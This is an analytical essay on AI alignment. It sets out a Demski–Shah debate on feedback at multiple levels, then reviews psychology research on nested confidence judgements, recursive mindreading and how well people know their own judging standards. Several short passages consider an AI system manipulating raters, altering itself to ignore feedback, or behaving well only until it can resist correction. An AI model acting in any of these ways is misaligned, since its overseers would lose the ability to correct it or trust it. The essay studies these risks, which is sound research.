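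A second commenter shared both intuitions but questioned the claim that there are fewer concepts at higher levels, since the number of possibilities grows enormously with each level. Three plans can be divided into acceptable and unacceptable in 8 ways, each of which is a standard for judging plans. Those 8 standards can be divided into good and bad in 256 ways, and those 256 can be divided in about 10^77 ways. The second commenter suspected that high-level concepts seem few because people are bad at telling them apart. It is often easier to work out what a particular action will lead to than what will follow from adopting an ethical system, and philosophers seem more confused about the nature of ethics than about ethics itself. The first commenter agreed, and now claimed only that if there is good feedback at the higher levels, there are probably fewer concepts to learn there.

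If the second commenter is right, agreement is a poor guide to quality at high levels. Two people may both endorse "respect what the rater meant" and think they agree, when one would apply it to the rater's momentary wishes and the other to the rater's considered ones. They would discover the disagreement only in a case where those wishes differ.

### Demski's replies

Demski agreed that the barrier was significant, and that the scheme would work only if people could provide a lot of information about a good number of levels. But Demski said the aim was a system that could accept feedback at any level, without needing it at every level. Shah asked why a system should be able to accept feedback that never comes, and whether Demski would be happy with a system limited to five levels if people could give no useful feedback at level 6 or above.

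Demski compared the proposal to Bayes' theorem, which tells a reasoner how to update on any proposition. People only ever observe a few kinds of proposition, but that would have been no reason for Bayes to leave out the rest. Demski wanted a system that reasons well at every level, and saw accepting feedback at every level as the best available test of that. The same kinds of problem had also turned up at one level after another, so a general solution seemed better than moving them up again. Shah accepted this aim and agreed that a fixed number of levels would be a mistake, but still didn't see how feedback at one level would improve the others.

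Demski explains that when someone criticises one of the system's level-3 judgements, the next generation must do better on it. Since a compact system uses the same parts at many levels, the change will affect other levels too. The criticism is also an example of a level-4 judgement, so the system can learn from it how to judge at level 4. Level 5 must then approve of that way of judging, and so on upward.

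This demands less of people, but a mistaken remark would spread just as a sound one would. If the tenant's advice about letters is too broad, a system that shares lessons efficiently will apply it well beyond letters and also learn that advice this broad is acceptable. Demski's reply therefore reduces the number of levels at which people must judge well, but makes bad judgments at the remaining levels more harmful.

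Demski also replies that some advice applies directly at all levels, so nobody has to extend it. People might teach the system to reason sensibly about probabilities, or to check whether any part of itself is pursuing a hidden goal, and both would be useful wherever it makes judgements. This is plausible for a handful of principles, but they are also the most abstract advice anyone could give, so Shah's objection applies to them most strongly. Occam's razor, for example, seems sound everywhere, yet Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity doesn't distinguish what a person wants from what they want to avoid. Demski did write that Occam's razor would need other information to supplement it. But finding where a general rule fails is itself a level-2 judgement, and in this case it took a proof.

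Demski also argued that people reveal their higher-level views through what they do. If they habitually reason in a certain way, they probably endorse it, so level-1 behaviour is some evidence about level 2. Because people also have habits they don't endorse, Demski would have the system treat this inference with caution. The system would learn where the inference fails from examples and direct instruction. The idea helps with Shah's objection, since behaviour consists of concrete cases, where people are supposed to be most reliable. But observation alone can't distinguish habits people endorse from habits they would disown, so the idea needs an independent way to tell them apart.

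The most ambitious reply deals with levels that people can't handle at all. Demski supposed that people fail from level 6 upward only because they can't keep so many levels in mind at once. The system should then act on the feedback they would have given with more working memory, as long as they agree that people with more working memory reason better. Demski warned that someone would have to explicitly teach the system to do this, because the most consistent and obvious way to extend the pattern of human judgements is to copy "human ineptitude at those higher levels".

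This reply assumes that working memory is what limits people's feedback. That may well be true at level 6, but Shah's complaint was that relevant cases don't occur to people. A tenant with twice the working memory might still never think of contracts, while a tenant with an ordinary memory would notice the problem if shown a contract. The remedy might be to show people more cases, or to have the system search for cases where their advice gives bad results and ask about those. Laboratory findings on how many levels people can manage, such as Recht and colleagues' result in a simple visual task, are more relevant to Demski's assumption than to Shah's complaint. The system's reports would also be hard to check, because nobody can ask the person with the better memory. If a system reports that such a person would have approved of its reasoning, its developers have to decide whether to believe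 it.

Shah asked twice for concrete examples of high-level feedback, and Demski's answers stayed fairly general. Neither gave a worked example of a person's feedback at level 3 or 4 improving a system, so the exchange shows what the proposal would need in order to work, but not whether those conditions hold.

### Whether early feedback can lock in a bad reading

If feedback changes how a system interprets later feedback, the first few pieces could matter far more than the rest. Shah worried that they might lock in a bad interpretation, or even make the system ignore all later feedback. Demski replied that developers could in principle restart training after each new piece of feedback, so that all of it counts from the beginning. Shah thought this led to a dilemma. If the order of feedback matters, bad early feedback can lock in a bad outcome, but if the order doesn't matter, the system can't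 improve its interpretation over time.

Demski proposes keeping all the feedback in one pool and reading it repeatedly. Suppose the tenant has given 30 low marks to short letters and added one remark, "don't conclude that I want long ones". At first the simple scoring rule counts only the marks and selects systems that tend to favour long letters. Those systems have also learned a good deal of English and general knowledge from other examples. They then read the whole pool, including the remark, and if they understand it, the systems they select will stop favouring long letters. When the tenant makes another remark, it goes into the pool and the process starts again with the simple rule, so it makes no difference when a remark was made.

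The restart answers the dilemma because the order of the feedback no longer matters, while the reading still improves from round to round. Shah still kept asking whether the first feedback would determine the first generation. Demski agreed that it would in the system described in the post, but not in one that restarts. Shah still didn't follow, suspected that they had different systems in mind, and dropped the question.

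Part of the worry remains because the result still depends on which reading comes first. If the first generation is so confident that the tenant likes long letters that it dismisses the remark as a slip, the next generation will inherit the mistake. Demski's safeguard is that people can add strong marks to the pool against systems that dismiss such remarks, and against systems that fail to penalise those systems. But people must foresee or notice the failure before they can give this meta-level feedback. Demski also said that restarting after every remark would take far too many resources in practice. Real systems would have to restart less often, and between restarts a half-trained system could stop responding to feedback on the matters where it was confident that people were mistaken.

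The same difficulty appears in "Complete Feedback", a later post in Demski's series. It builds on logical induction, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty in which simple programs called traders bet on statements, and the market prices serve as the system's beliefs. A trainer gives feedback by adding a trader. The idea depends on the system learning well about everything, including its own reasoning, and Demski expected a modified logical induction criterion to ensure this. One reader asked to see the mathematics spelled out and to know how adding a trader amounts to giving feedback.

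Demski left open whether such a system could avoid both the incentive to manipulate people and the incentive to ignore their feedback. If it treats feedback from manipulated people as corrupt, it has less reason to manipulate them. But a system that can dismiss feedback as corrupt might also alter itself to ignore all future feedback of that kind, which would be very bad if it was wrong about which feedback was legitimate. To correct it, people would have to convince it that they had not been manipulated.

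### A good-enough reading

Shah also questioned whether learning at every level was necessary. A fixed way of reading feedback might be good enough if it led to good outcomes, even if it missed some of what people meant. Shah thought things would probably be fine if a system had learned a decent notion of being helpful or corrigible (open to correction). Shah suspected that even the Boltzmann model works simply because it treats feedback as uncertain.

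Shah added that developers could train a system using a crude interpretation of feedback and still produce one that interprets people much more carefully. That system could apply this skill to remarks at any level, much as a human brain applies similar rules of thumb at every level. If so, developers would not need a special procedure for feedback about feedback.

Demski doubted that any fixed interpretation of feedback would keep working in a sufficiently powerful system. Taken far enough, the Boltzmann model implies that people value most whatever they do most often, which is wrong wherever mistakes are more common than good choices. Corrigibility also involves more than one level, because a corrigible system has to be cautious about whether it shares people's aims and about whether it is cautious enough.

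Shah accepted the point about the Boltzmann model, and replied that developers should improve the reading as their systems become more capable. Shah didn't think they needed a method that works for arbitrarily capable systems, and increasingly doubted that anyone would find one. Shah thought they needed to be able to notice when a method stops working, fix it and continue, with each generation of systems helping to design the next. Shah suggested, for example, training a system to fall back on a safe default outside a list of approved situations, and extending the list over time. If the method failed to keep up, the system would become less useful rather than dangerous.

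This plan requires that developers can see the failures. Shah acknowledged that it fails if a system behaves well only until it can resist correction. Demski worried that developers might misjudge how capable a system is and so rely on checks that were too weak for it. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, could imitate many kinds of people moderately well, and Demski took this as a sign that it was smarter than it appeared in any one conversation. Shah thought that some checks might keep working as computing power and data grew by many orders of magnitude, and that developers could inspect a system's reasoning and test it in hypothetical situations before relying on it.

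They also disagreed about what the proposal adds to learning from comparisons, the method behind RLHF. Demski pointed to the story that judges are harsher just before lunch. A system that learns only from their decisions will treat the harshness as a preference, even though the judges would call it an error. A system that accepts interpretive feedback could learn from the judges that it is an error. This is an advantage, but it only requires people to recognise a bias in their own judgements when someone describes it to them, which is much easier than giving sound feedback at level 6.

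Shah did like another of Demski's aims, which was to do as well as possible given the limits of human reasoning. If people can say what is wrong with the way a system learns, they should be able to tell the system, and it should take that into account. The system could then adopt any method that they could describe as better. By this standard, people's judgements need not be reliable in any absolute sense, since the system only has to use the best of what they can offer. But it can't use objections that don't occur to them, so if Shah is right to doubt people's abstract judgement, that weakness would limit how well the system could do.

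Shah encountered a similar problem at level 1 in later work. A training method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") rewards each action a system takes according to an overseer's approval of it, never according to what happens afterwards. This removes the incentive for elaborate schemes whose benefits come many steps later, but the overseer must judge in advance whether an action is a good idea. In remarks from about 2025, listed on the Alignment Forum under *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, Shah said that how to give this approval so that the system performs well was "by far the biggest open question", and didn't think anyone had even tried to answer it. Shah expected developers to get better at it with practice, and admitted that the first experiments had avoided much of the difficulty of realistic use.

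## Experiments on nested judgements

Demski and Shah argued about level 6 without data on how people do at level 2 or 3. Psychologists have collected such data in two kinds of experiment. In one, people answer a question, report how sure they are, then judge how good that confidence rating was, and so on. In the other, they follow chains of belief such as "Anna thinks that Ben thinks that Clara has the keys". Experimenters know the right answers in both, so they can measure how performance changes as levels are added.

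### Confidence in confidence

Recht and colleagues tested the most levels of nested judgement. Twelve practised observers, three of them members of the research team, saw two striped patches for half a second and reported which had the broader stripes. They were right 78% of the time on average. After each answer they reported high or low confidence (level 1). After every second answer they also chose which of their last two confidence ratings better reflected how they had done (level 2), then reported high or low confidence in that choice (level 3). Each observer judged 800 pairs of patches and made 400 choices between ratings.

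A low confidence rating can be better than a high one, because someone who guesses and reports low confidence has judged the situation well, while someone who reports high confidence despite private doubts may not have. The observers understood this and chose a low rating over a high one in 34% of trials on average, so they weren't just picking the answer they felt surer about.

Recht and colleagues scored each judgement by how well it separated good judgements from bad ones at the level below. In an invented example, when an observer chose a confidence rating as the better one, the answer it rated was right 90% of the time if confidence was high and 60% if it was low. For the ratings the observer declined, the figures were 80% and 70%. The gap is 30 points for the chosen ratings and only 10 for the declined ones, so the observer can tell good ratings from bad. If the difference between those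 two gaps is larger when the observer felt sure of the choice, the level-3 judgement is also informative. The twelve observers' answers showed this pattern, and the level-3 result was statistically clear.

Recht and colleagues compared each person with an ideal observer, a simulated person with the same eyesight who uses all the available evidence. Most people came close to the ideal at level 1 and fell further behind at levels 2 and 3, though a few came closer to it at a higher level than at a lower one.

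The ideal observer gets a noisy impression of how much the stripes differ in each pair of patches, and reports high confidence if the impression is stronger than some threshold, say 1. Suppose the first impression has a strength of 0.2 and the second 1.1. The first gets a low rating and is 0.8 from the threshold, while the second gets a high rating but is only 0.1 from it. The second rating could easily have been low instead, so the observer chooses the first. At level 3, it compares the two distances and reports high confidence if they differ by enough. Each level adds a subtraction to the same two impressions, and the observer never examines how it reached the judgement below.

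Even an ideal observer gains less from each further level of judgement. Recht and colleagues calculate that it would take up to 8,000 trials to tell an ideal observer from a random one at level 4 with about the precision they had at level 2. They conclude that judgements beyond level 3 are unlikely to be useful in practice. The quality of the original answers also limits nested judgements. If people can barely see the difference between the patches, they have little evidence to re-examine, and if they are nearly always right, there are few bad ratings to find.

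Real observers also add noise. In the model that Recht and colleagues prefer, some of this noise affects the impression itself and carries over to every later judgement, while the rest affects only the current response. They included the second kind because some observers improved at a higher level, which could not happen if all the noise accumulated. But the data barely favour this model over a simpler one that adds the same amount of noise at each step. After a correction for the possibility that the models do equally well, the probabilities were 0.38 for the preferred model, 0.33 for the simpler one and 0.29 for a third. The experiment shows that performance tends to decline with each step, but doesn't establish why.

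The type of question may be part of the reason. Ten of the observers returned for two more experiments. In one, Recht and colleagues moved the comparison between two trials down to level 1 and put a high-or-low rating at level 2. Comparing two trials was noisier than rating one, whichever level it was at. A developer who finds that people give poor feedback at level 2 should therefore try asking in another way before concluding that the level is the problem. The other experiment left out the higher-level questions, and the observers' confidence ratings were about as good as before, so answering those questions had not disrupted the simpler judgement.

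### One judgement on a finer scale

Zheng and colleagues asked whether judging one's confidence involves anything that the confidence itself doesn't already contain. Their 36 online participants compared squares of dots in two blocks of 400 trials. In one block they reported high or low confidence and then how certain they were of that rating. In the other they gave a single confidence rating from 1 to 4. The two sets of answers correspond:

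| Single rating | Confidence | Certainty about that confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | High |
| 2 | Low | Low |
| 3 | High | Low |
| 4 | High | High |

The researchers then calculated metacognitive efficiency, which measures how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, given how well they do the task. A score of 1 means they use all the evidence behind their answers when rating their confidence. People could apparently tell when their confidence ratings were reliable. With the two-part question, efficiency averaged 0.96 when they were certain of their rating and 0.46 when they weren't.

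But the single rating gave almost the same result, even though people in that block had judged only their answers. Efficiency was 0.98 for ratings of 1 and 4, and 0.45 for ratings of 2 and 3. This makes sense if people have one graded feeling of certainty, which each method divides into four parts. Someone testing bathwater could call it hot or cold and then add "very" or "slightly", or could choose from four temperatures. The word "slightly" describes the water, not the first judgement. Ratings of 2 and 3 are also bound to separate right answers from wrong ones less well, because they come from similar evidence.

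Accuracy and answering speed matched too, at all four ratings. Zheng and colleagues found no additional noise in the confidence judgements, though a separate process for judging confidence might be expected to add some, since confidence ratings are usually noisier than the answers they refer to. They also checked whether people had learned the four-point scale in one block and carried it into the other. The results were the same for those who saw the two-part question first, which makes this unlikely, though people could have treated the two parts as a single scale without having seen one. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a separate process, and that their conclusion may not apply beyond perception.

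A test by Sherman and Seth, in *Knowing that you know that you know?*, leads to a similar conclusion. They presented each comparison of dots as an exam, and 30 people with no special training predicted their grade, from A to D. After every two exams, people tried to pick the prediction that better matched their real result. They were right 68% of the time, against 50% by chance, and still right 60% of the time when they had predicted the same grade twice.

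Favouring the more extreme rating works here because an A or a D usually means that someone has strong evidence about how they did, while a B or C means they are less sure. Sherman and Seth tested whether people relied on this rule of thumb by looking only at pairs where both grades were B or C. In the full data, the chosen predictions had separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the declined ones, by 0.04 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among the Bs and Cs, this advantage disappeared. The analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Even in the full data, the chosen predictions had no advantage in metacognitive efficiency, the measure Zheng and colleagues used.

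Sherman and Seth also reanalysed Recht and colleagues' data. The chosen ratings had an advantage of 0.05 overall. When both ratings in a pair were the same, the advantage was 0.04 and no longer statistically significant. Because the advantage fell so little and the estimate was less precise, this comparison alone is weak evidence that the ability depends on the heuristic.

A better reason to think that the heuristic matters in both experiments is that it is close to the best way of doing the task. Recht and colleagues' ideal observer chooses the impression that lies further from the threshold, which is the same as choosing the more extreme feeling of confidence. Because people can do the task so well this way, their success doesn't show that they can examine their own judgement and find something wrong with it.

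In the two online experiments of *Think twice*, people rated their confidence in an answer and then reassessed that rating. The second ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the first did. Asking raters to reconsider may therefore improve their level-1 judgements, whether or not it involves a separate level-2 skill.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Chains of belief are a different kind of nesting. Someone working out what Anna thinks Ben thinks only has to keep track of who believes what, not evaluate either of them. Psychologists call this recursive mindreading. Some count the participant's own belief as a step in the chain and others don't. If it isn't counted, "Anna thinks that Ben thinks that Clara has the keys" has two steps.

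In 1998 Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall introduced the task that most later studies used. People hear stories about complicated social situations and answer questions about what the characters think, want and believe about each other. People did well with up to four levels of nesting and much worse at the fifth.

In *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015) doubted that this was a real limit. They examined 50 of the task's questions about mental states and found that seven had no answer in the story. Another 13 weren't true chains of mental states. One, intended to have four steps, said that Simon imagined that Betty wanted to marry Edward, but that Edward wanted to marry Susan, whom Jim would have liked to marry. A listener can check this as three separate claims, none with more than two steps.

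Researchers wrote four new stories and filmed each twice, once with actors and once with a narrator. Sixty-six students watched the films and then, for each question, chose which of two further clips fitted the story. Some of these clips were acted and some narrated. The students were right about 90% of the time, and their accuracy did not reliably fall as the nesting increased from one step to seven. It was just as high for questions about other nested relations, such as who owns what.

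The acted scenes had some advantage. As the chains got longer, students replayed the clips more often before answering, except when the clips showed actors and the question was about mental states. O'Grady and colleagues suggest that people follow others' thoughts easily in the kind of setting where they normally do it. But the acted scenes don't explain the high scores by themselves, because students also did well with narrated stories, and the hardest combination was an acted story with narrated questions.

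Valle, Massaro and colleagues (2015), in *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, found the drop at a different point. They gave the 1998 task to 110 Italians, from 14-year-olds to young adults. Average scores for one to five steps were 99%, 97%, 84%, 87% and 86%, so performance fell after the second step and then stayed about the same. The participants also read a story about three brothers and an object that moves while some of them aren't looking, then answered questions about the brothers' beliefs and explained their answers. Out of a maximum of 1.5, they averaged 0.87 with two steps and only 0.40 with three. People who did well at three steps in one task were only slightly more likely to do well in the other, and this link disappeared once Valle and colleagues controlled for working memory and language comprehension. Results on the two tasks should have been much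 more closely related if there were a single limit to how many steps people can manage.

### Shortcuts through the chain

A later pair of experiments explains much of the disagreement. Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is recursive "mindreading" really an exception to limitations on recursive thinking?*, noticed that people can often answer a question about a long chain by following only part of it. They took a nine-step question whose answer was "false" and shortened the chain in 16 ways, eight from each end, and the answer was still "false" in 14 of them. They found this or a similar problem in more than half of the questions used by O'Grady and colleagues and in a 2017 study by Oesch and Dunbar.

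So they wrote stories in which shortcuts usually give the wrong answer. In one, a girl called Mary hides her brother Peter's drawing behind a bush, and the wind blows it under the car. Mum sees this and goes indoors. Dad then tells Mary to take the drawing to the kitchen. Gran goes with her, but on the way suggests Mum's study instead. The question is where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the drawing is. Gran thinks it's in the study. Dad thinks Gran thinks it's in the kitchen. Mum, who heard neither plan, thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks it's under the car. Anyone who stops partway through this chain will usually choose the wrong place.

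Participants chose from seven answers and could reread the story while answering. In the first experiment, they answered 80% of questions about the older stories correctly, but only 17% of those about the new ones, close to the 14% expected from guessing. A bonus of $4 for getting everything right made no significant difference. These participants had read the older stories first and might have been tired or confused, so Wilson and colleagues gave only the new stories to a second group, who got 15% right.

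Another group did much better on the new questions with help, which suggests that the questions were answerable. They could earn £10, and the instructions encouraged them to take their time and use pen and paper. They also built up to the full question one character at a time. They got 45% right at five steps, though their score on one of the two stories was still no better than chance. Most of them answered correctly for both stories only at one and two steps.

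| Task | Possible answers | Correct at five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 task (Valle and colleagues) | 2 | 86% |
| Filmed stories (O'Grady and colleagues) | 2 | About 90%, averaged over one to seven steps |
| Older stories (Wilson and colleagues) | 7 | 80% |
| New stories, no help | 7 | 17% and 15% |
| New stories, with help and a £10 bonus | 7 | 45% |

Guessing affects these figures differently because the number of possible answers varies. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed at random, 86% correct with two possible answers would mean that 72% knew it. With seven possible answers, 45% correct would mean that about 36% knew it, and 17% correct would mean that only about 3% did.

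Wilson and colleagues used written stories, so they haven't shown that people would fail with acted scenes designed to prevent shortcuts. But their results do show that a high score on a five-step question doesn't establish five-step reasoning. This may apply to O'Grady and colleagues' study, where students' confidence fell as the chains of mental states grew longer, although their accuracy didn't. O'Grady and colleagues interpret this as a mistaken belief that long chains are hard. The same pattern would also appear if students were losing track of the chain and finding the right clip by some easier route.

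### Working memory

Long chains are hard partly because the possibilities multiply. With two people and two hiding places, there are four possible beliefs about where something is, since either person could have either place in mind. Wilson and colleagues calculate that each further step doubles the number, giving 64 possibilities at five steps. With three people, each further step multiplies the number by four, giving 1,536 at five steps. The researchers think performance falls so fast because working memory, which holds information while people use it, is limited.

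Direct measurements show a weaker link. Valle and colleagues tested working memory by having people listen to groups of sentences, judge whether each was true, and then recall the last word of each. Scores on this test correlated at 0.25 with scores on the 1998 task, so working memory accounted for about 6% of the variance in performance. *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* also reports a connection. Working memory could still be the main limit on following long chains, because the 1998 task lets people avoid following them, and a test that people can pass with little effort won't separate those with good memories from those with poor ones.

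The help that Wilson and colleagues gave is more relevant to Demski's suggestion that a system should act on the feedback people would give if they had more working memory. Pen and paper serve as extra memory, and the group that was free to use them did three times as well. But that group also had more money at stake, more encouragement and a demonstration of a good strategy, so we can't tell how much the extra memory contributed. Even with this help, more than half of the answers were wrong.

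### What carries over to training

The confidence experiments bear on whether to send only doubtful verdicts to a second judge, which depends on raters being more confident when they are right. In simple visual tasks, they are. A rating scale with several points also seems to provide the same information as a separate question about confidence. These findings may well not hold when raters judge written answers. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, warn that research on confidence has concentrated on simple, discrete decisions. A rater comparing two pages of legal advice, by contrast, may be sure of one paragraph, unsure of another and unaware that a third matters. A developer could easily check by asking some raters for both a scale rating and a separate confidence judgement, then comparing the results with known answers.

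The mindreading experiments are relevant to how people adapt their feedback to the system that receives it. Suppose a rater gives a good long answer a low mark because the system seems to believe that the rater wants length. The rater is reasoning about the system's belief about a wish, a chain of two steps that most people can manage. The chain gets longer if the system is designed to expect such adjustments and the rater allows for that too. Wilson and colleagues note that players in economic games also mostly reason one or two steps ahead. A system that assumes its raters think five steps ahead would therefore usually misinterpret their feedback. Milli and Dragan also warn against assuming too many layers.

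Neither kind of experiment tests whether people can find a flaw in a method of judging. Observers rating their own confidence can draw on a feeling that came with the answer, but a person judging someone else's evaluation, or an AI system's, has no such feeling and must look at the reasons. Participants can answer a mindreading question from a story they have just read or watched, whereas the tenant is not told that the advice about letters will one day be applied to a contract. Shah doubted that people would think of such cases, and participants in these experiments don't have to, because the experimenter has already given them all the relevant information.

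## Experiments on stating one's standards and judging in the abstract

A rater who says "discount my ratings of long answers" is making a claim about their own mind. The advice helps only if length did sway the ratings and the rater knows it. The advice is also general, so the rater has to think of the kinds of answer it will cover, including some they have never seen. Psychologists have tested how well people can identify what sways their judgments and how well they can anticipate the cases a general rule will cover, though mostly in people judging things like job applicants, shares and cars that won't start.

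### The reasons people give

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to how they reach a judgement. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

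People also reported influences that weren't there. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one. A system that relied on these reports and raised the ratings to correct for the noise would have made them less accurate.

In another study, students watched one of two versions of an interview with a lecturer who had a European accent. The lecturer acted warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Most of those who saw the cold version found the lecturer's looks, mannerisms and accent irritating, though these were essentially the same in both. They said these traits had made them dislike the lecturer, when in fact the dislike had made the traits irritating. A rater who dislikes an answer's conclusion could similarly come to find its tone annoying,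 and then tell the developer that the tone was the problem.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain a choice by asking what would plausibly lead anyone to make it. If so, an outsider should be able to explain it just as well. To test this, researchers had women read a file on an applicant for a counselling job. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had spilt coffee on the interviewer's desk or was someone the reader expected to meet. The readers judged the applicant in four ways and reported how each detail had influenced their judgments. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would influence their own.

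| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with the true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers and outsiders gave much the same answers whether or not those answers were right. Both groups were right about intelligence, where most people know what is supposed to count.

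These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each compares group averages for only five details. With five points, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with true values from about −0.85 to 0.9. Averages can also fail to show self-knowledge. If spilt coffee made half the readers warm to the applicant and the other half cool, and all of them reported this correctly, the average effect and the average report would both be near zero. A later reanalysis of the same experiment found clear evidence that readers had access to what had influenced them.

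Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, also question the stockings result. Suppose shoppers look from left to right and switch to each new pair if it seems no worse than the last. If the pairs are identical, they will end up with the rightmost one and will be telling the truth when they say they chose by quality. Similarly, someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one hasn't been swayed by the day of the week. Newell and Shanks add that later experiments found that people predicted their own responses better than observers did.

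This defends the shoppers' honesty, but it doesn't help a developer much, because the choices still depend on position and the shoppers' explanation wouldn't reveal it. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be especially likely to miss effects of order, position and contrast with the previous item. They also admitted to picking situations where they thought people would be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

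Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, note that the 1977 article became one of the most cited in consciousness research, yet no experimental programme continued its work. They asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Many didn't notice, and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. These explanations differed very little from the ones people gave for their real choices, so a developer couldn't have told the two apart by reading them.

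### Stated and fitted weights

Asking why someone made a single choice gives little to check the answer against. A better method is to collect many judgements, work out how much each feature influenced them, and compare this with what the judge reports. Researchers call the features cues, and they describe the judge with a formula:

score = a + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃

Each c is the value of a cue, each w is that cue's weight, and a is a starting score. Bishop and Trout's example of such a formula predicts the quality of a red Bordeaux from its age and the climate of its region. Here the formula predicts a person's judgements instead.

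Suppose a rater scores eight answers out of 10, and the answers differ in accuracy, clarity and length:

| Answer | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate and unclear | 2 | 5 |
| Inaccurate and clear | 3 | 6 |
| Accurate and unclear | 4 | 7 |
| Accurate and clear | 5 | 8 |

This rater gives long answers an average of 6.5 and short ones 3.5, so the fitted weight for length is 3 points. The weights for accuracy and clarity are 2 points (6 against 4) and 1 point (5.5 against 4.5). The researcher then asks the rater to divide 100 points among the cues by how much each mattered, and the rater gives 60 to accuracy, 30 to clarity and 10 to length. The correlation between the stated and fitted weights is about −0.4, which researchers would usually take as a sign of poor self-insight. Real judges are less consistent than this one, so researchers estimate the weights by regression, which finds the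 formula that best fits all the scores.

In 1971 Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the studies that had compared the weights people said they gave to cues with the weights fitted to their judgments, and found serious discrepancies in every one. People tended to overstate the importance of minor cues and understate their reliance on major ones. The next year, they and their colleagues reported on 13 professional stockbrokers who judged shares using eight cues. The correlation between stated and fitted weights was only 0.34, and each cue was the most important according to at least one broker.

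Nisbett and Wilson were struck instead by how much agreement these studies had found, since almost all of them showed at least some. They attributed this to training. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists learn explicit rules about what should count, and could probably have stated their weights before seeing any cases. Nisbett and Wilson suggested asking a broker what weights a colleague uses. If the answer predicts the first broker's decisions as well as that broker's own stated weights do, the stated weights aren't evidence of self-knowledge.

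### Why the comparison can mislead

Low correlations between stated and fitted weights can also come from the method. A fitted weight draws on perhaps a hundred judgements, while people usually state their weights once, at the end. Suppose a judge has perfect self-knowledge but finds the weights hard to put into numbers, so two attempts at stating them would correlate at only 0.5. If two sets of fitted weights would correlate at 0.9, the expected correlation between stated and fitted weights is √(0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.67.

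Artificial cases cause another problem. In real patients, being overweight and having high blood pressure tend to go together, so a doctor might look at whichever is available. Researchers often remove such links from their invented patients so that they can separate the effects of the two cues. If the doctor still looks at body weight for half of these patients and blood pressure for the rest, each cue's measured influence will be only about half what it would be if the doctor always used it. When the doctor truthfully calls both cues very important, researchers who compare that answer with the measured influence will count it as an error.

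The formula may also be wrong. Someone who compares each case with a similar one they remember isn't adding up weights, and will struggle to answer a question about them. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that researchers have to recover a judge's method twice, once from the decisions and once from the judge's description. A mismatch between the two need not mean poor self-insight, because either recovery could have failed.

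Reilly and Doherty asked an easier question in 1989 and 1992. They showed each person several sets of weights, one of them fitted to that person's own decisions, and asked them to pick out their own. People did far better at this than the usual comparison of stated and fitted weights would suggest, even though the correlations between the two were poor to moderate, as in earlier work.

Harries and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, repeated this with 32 British family doctors. The doctors had decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 invented patients, each described by 13 cues. Ten months later they looked at 12 bar charts of weights fitted to doctors' decisions, including their own, and chose the three that seemed closest to how they decided. Their choices included their own chart 48% of the time, against 25% by chance. When the charts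 showed the weights doctors had stated, the figure was 50%. If the doctors had simply been remembering what they said ten months earlier, they should have done clearly better with the stated weights.

Recognition doesn't reveal everything that affects people's decisions. In Reilly and Doherty's studies, formulas with fitted weights predicted new decisions better than formulas with stated weights in almost every case, so the decisions contained something that people couldn't put into numbers. In a second study, Harries and colleagues recorded which information 30 doctors looked up before deciding. The doctors' ratings of what had influenced them resembled what they had looked up, but not what had affected their decisions. They may have known which information they paid attention to, but not how they used it. Similarly, a rater who says "I always check the references" might be right and still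 give the references no weight when judging.

Other ways of asking people about their standards have also helped. Newell and Shanks describe a study in which 19 flight instructors explained their standards in structured interviews. For 12 of them, their stated standards predicted their judgements better than fitted weights did. In another experiment, people learning a prediction task reported after every trial how much they had relied on each cue. Their reports closely matched the fitted weights, and reporting didn't change how well they did the task. A developer who wants interpretive feedback would do better to ask for it with each rating, or to offer raters several descriptions of how they judge, than to ask for general advice at the end of the week.

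### Homes and films

The most favourable evidence comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of films, each described in a table of nine attributes, and then reported how much they had cared about each attribute. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that everyone chooses by a weighted sum of the attributes. Morris and colleagues fitted several methods to each person's choices, including shortcuts such as using only one attribute, and found that only 40% of people used the full weighted sum.

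The average correlation between a person's stated and fitted weights was 0.80 in one study of the homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for the films. About half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, whose predictions of this correlation averaged 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

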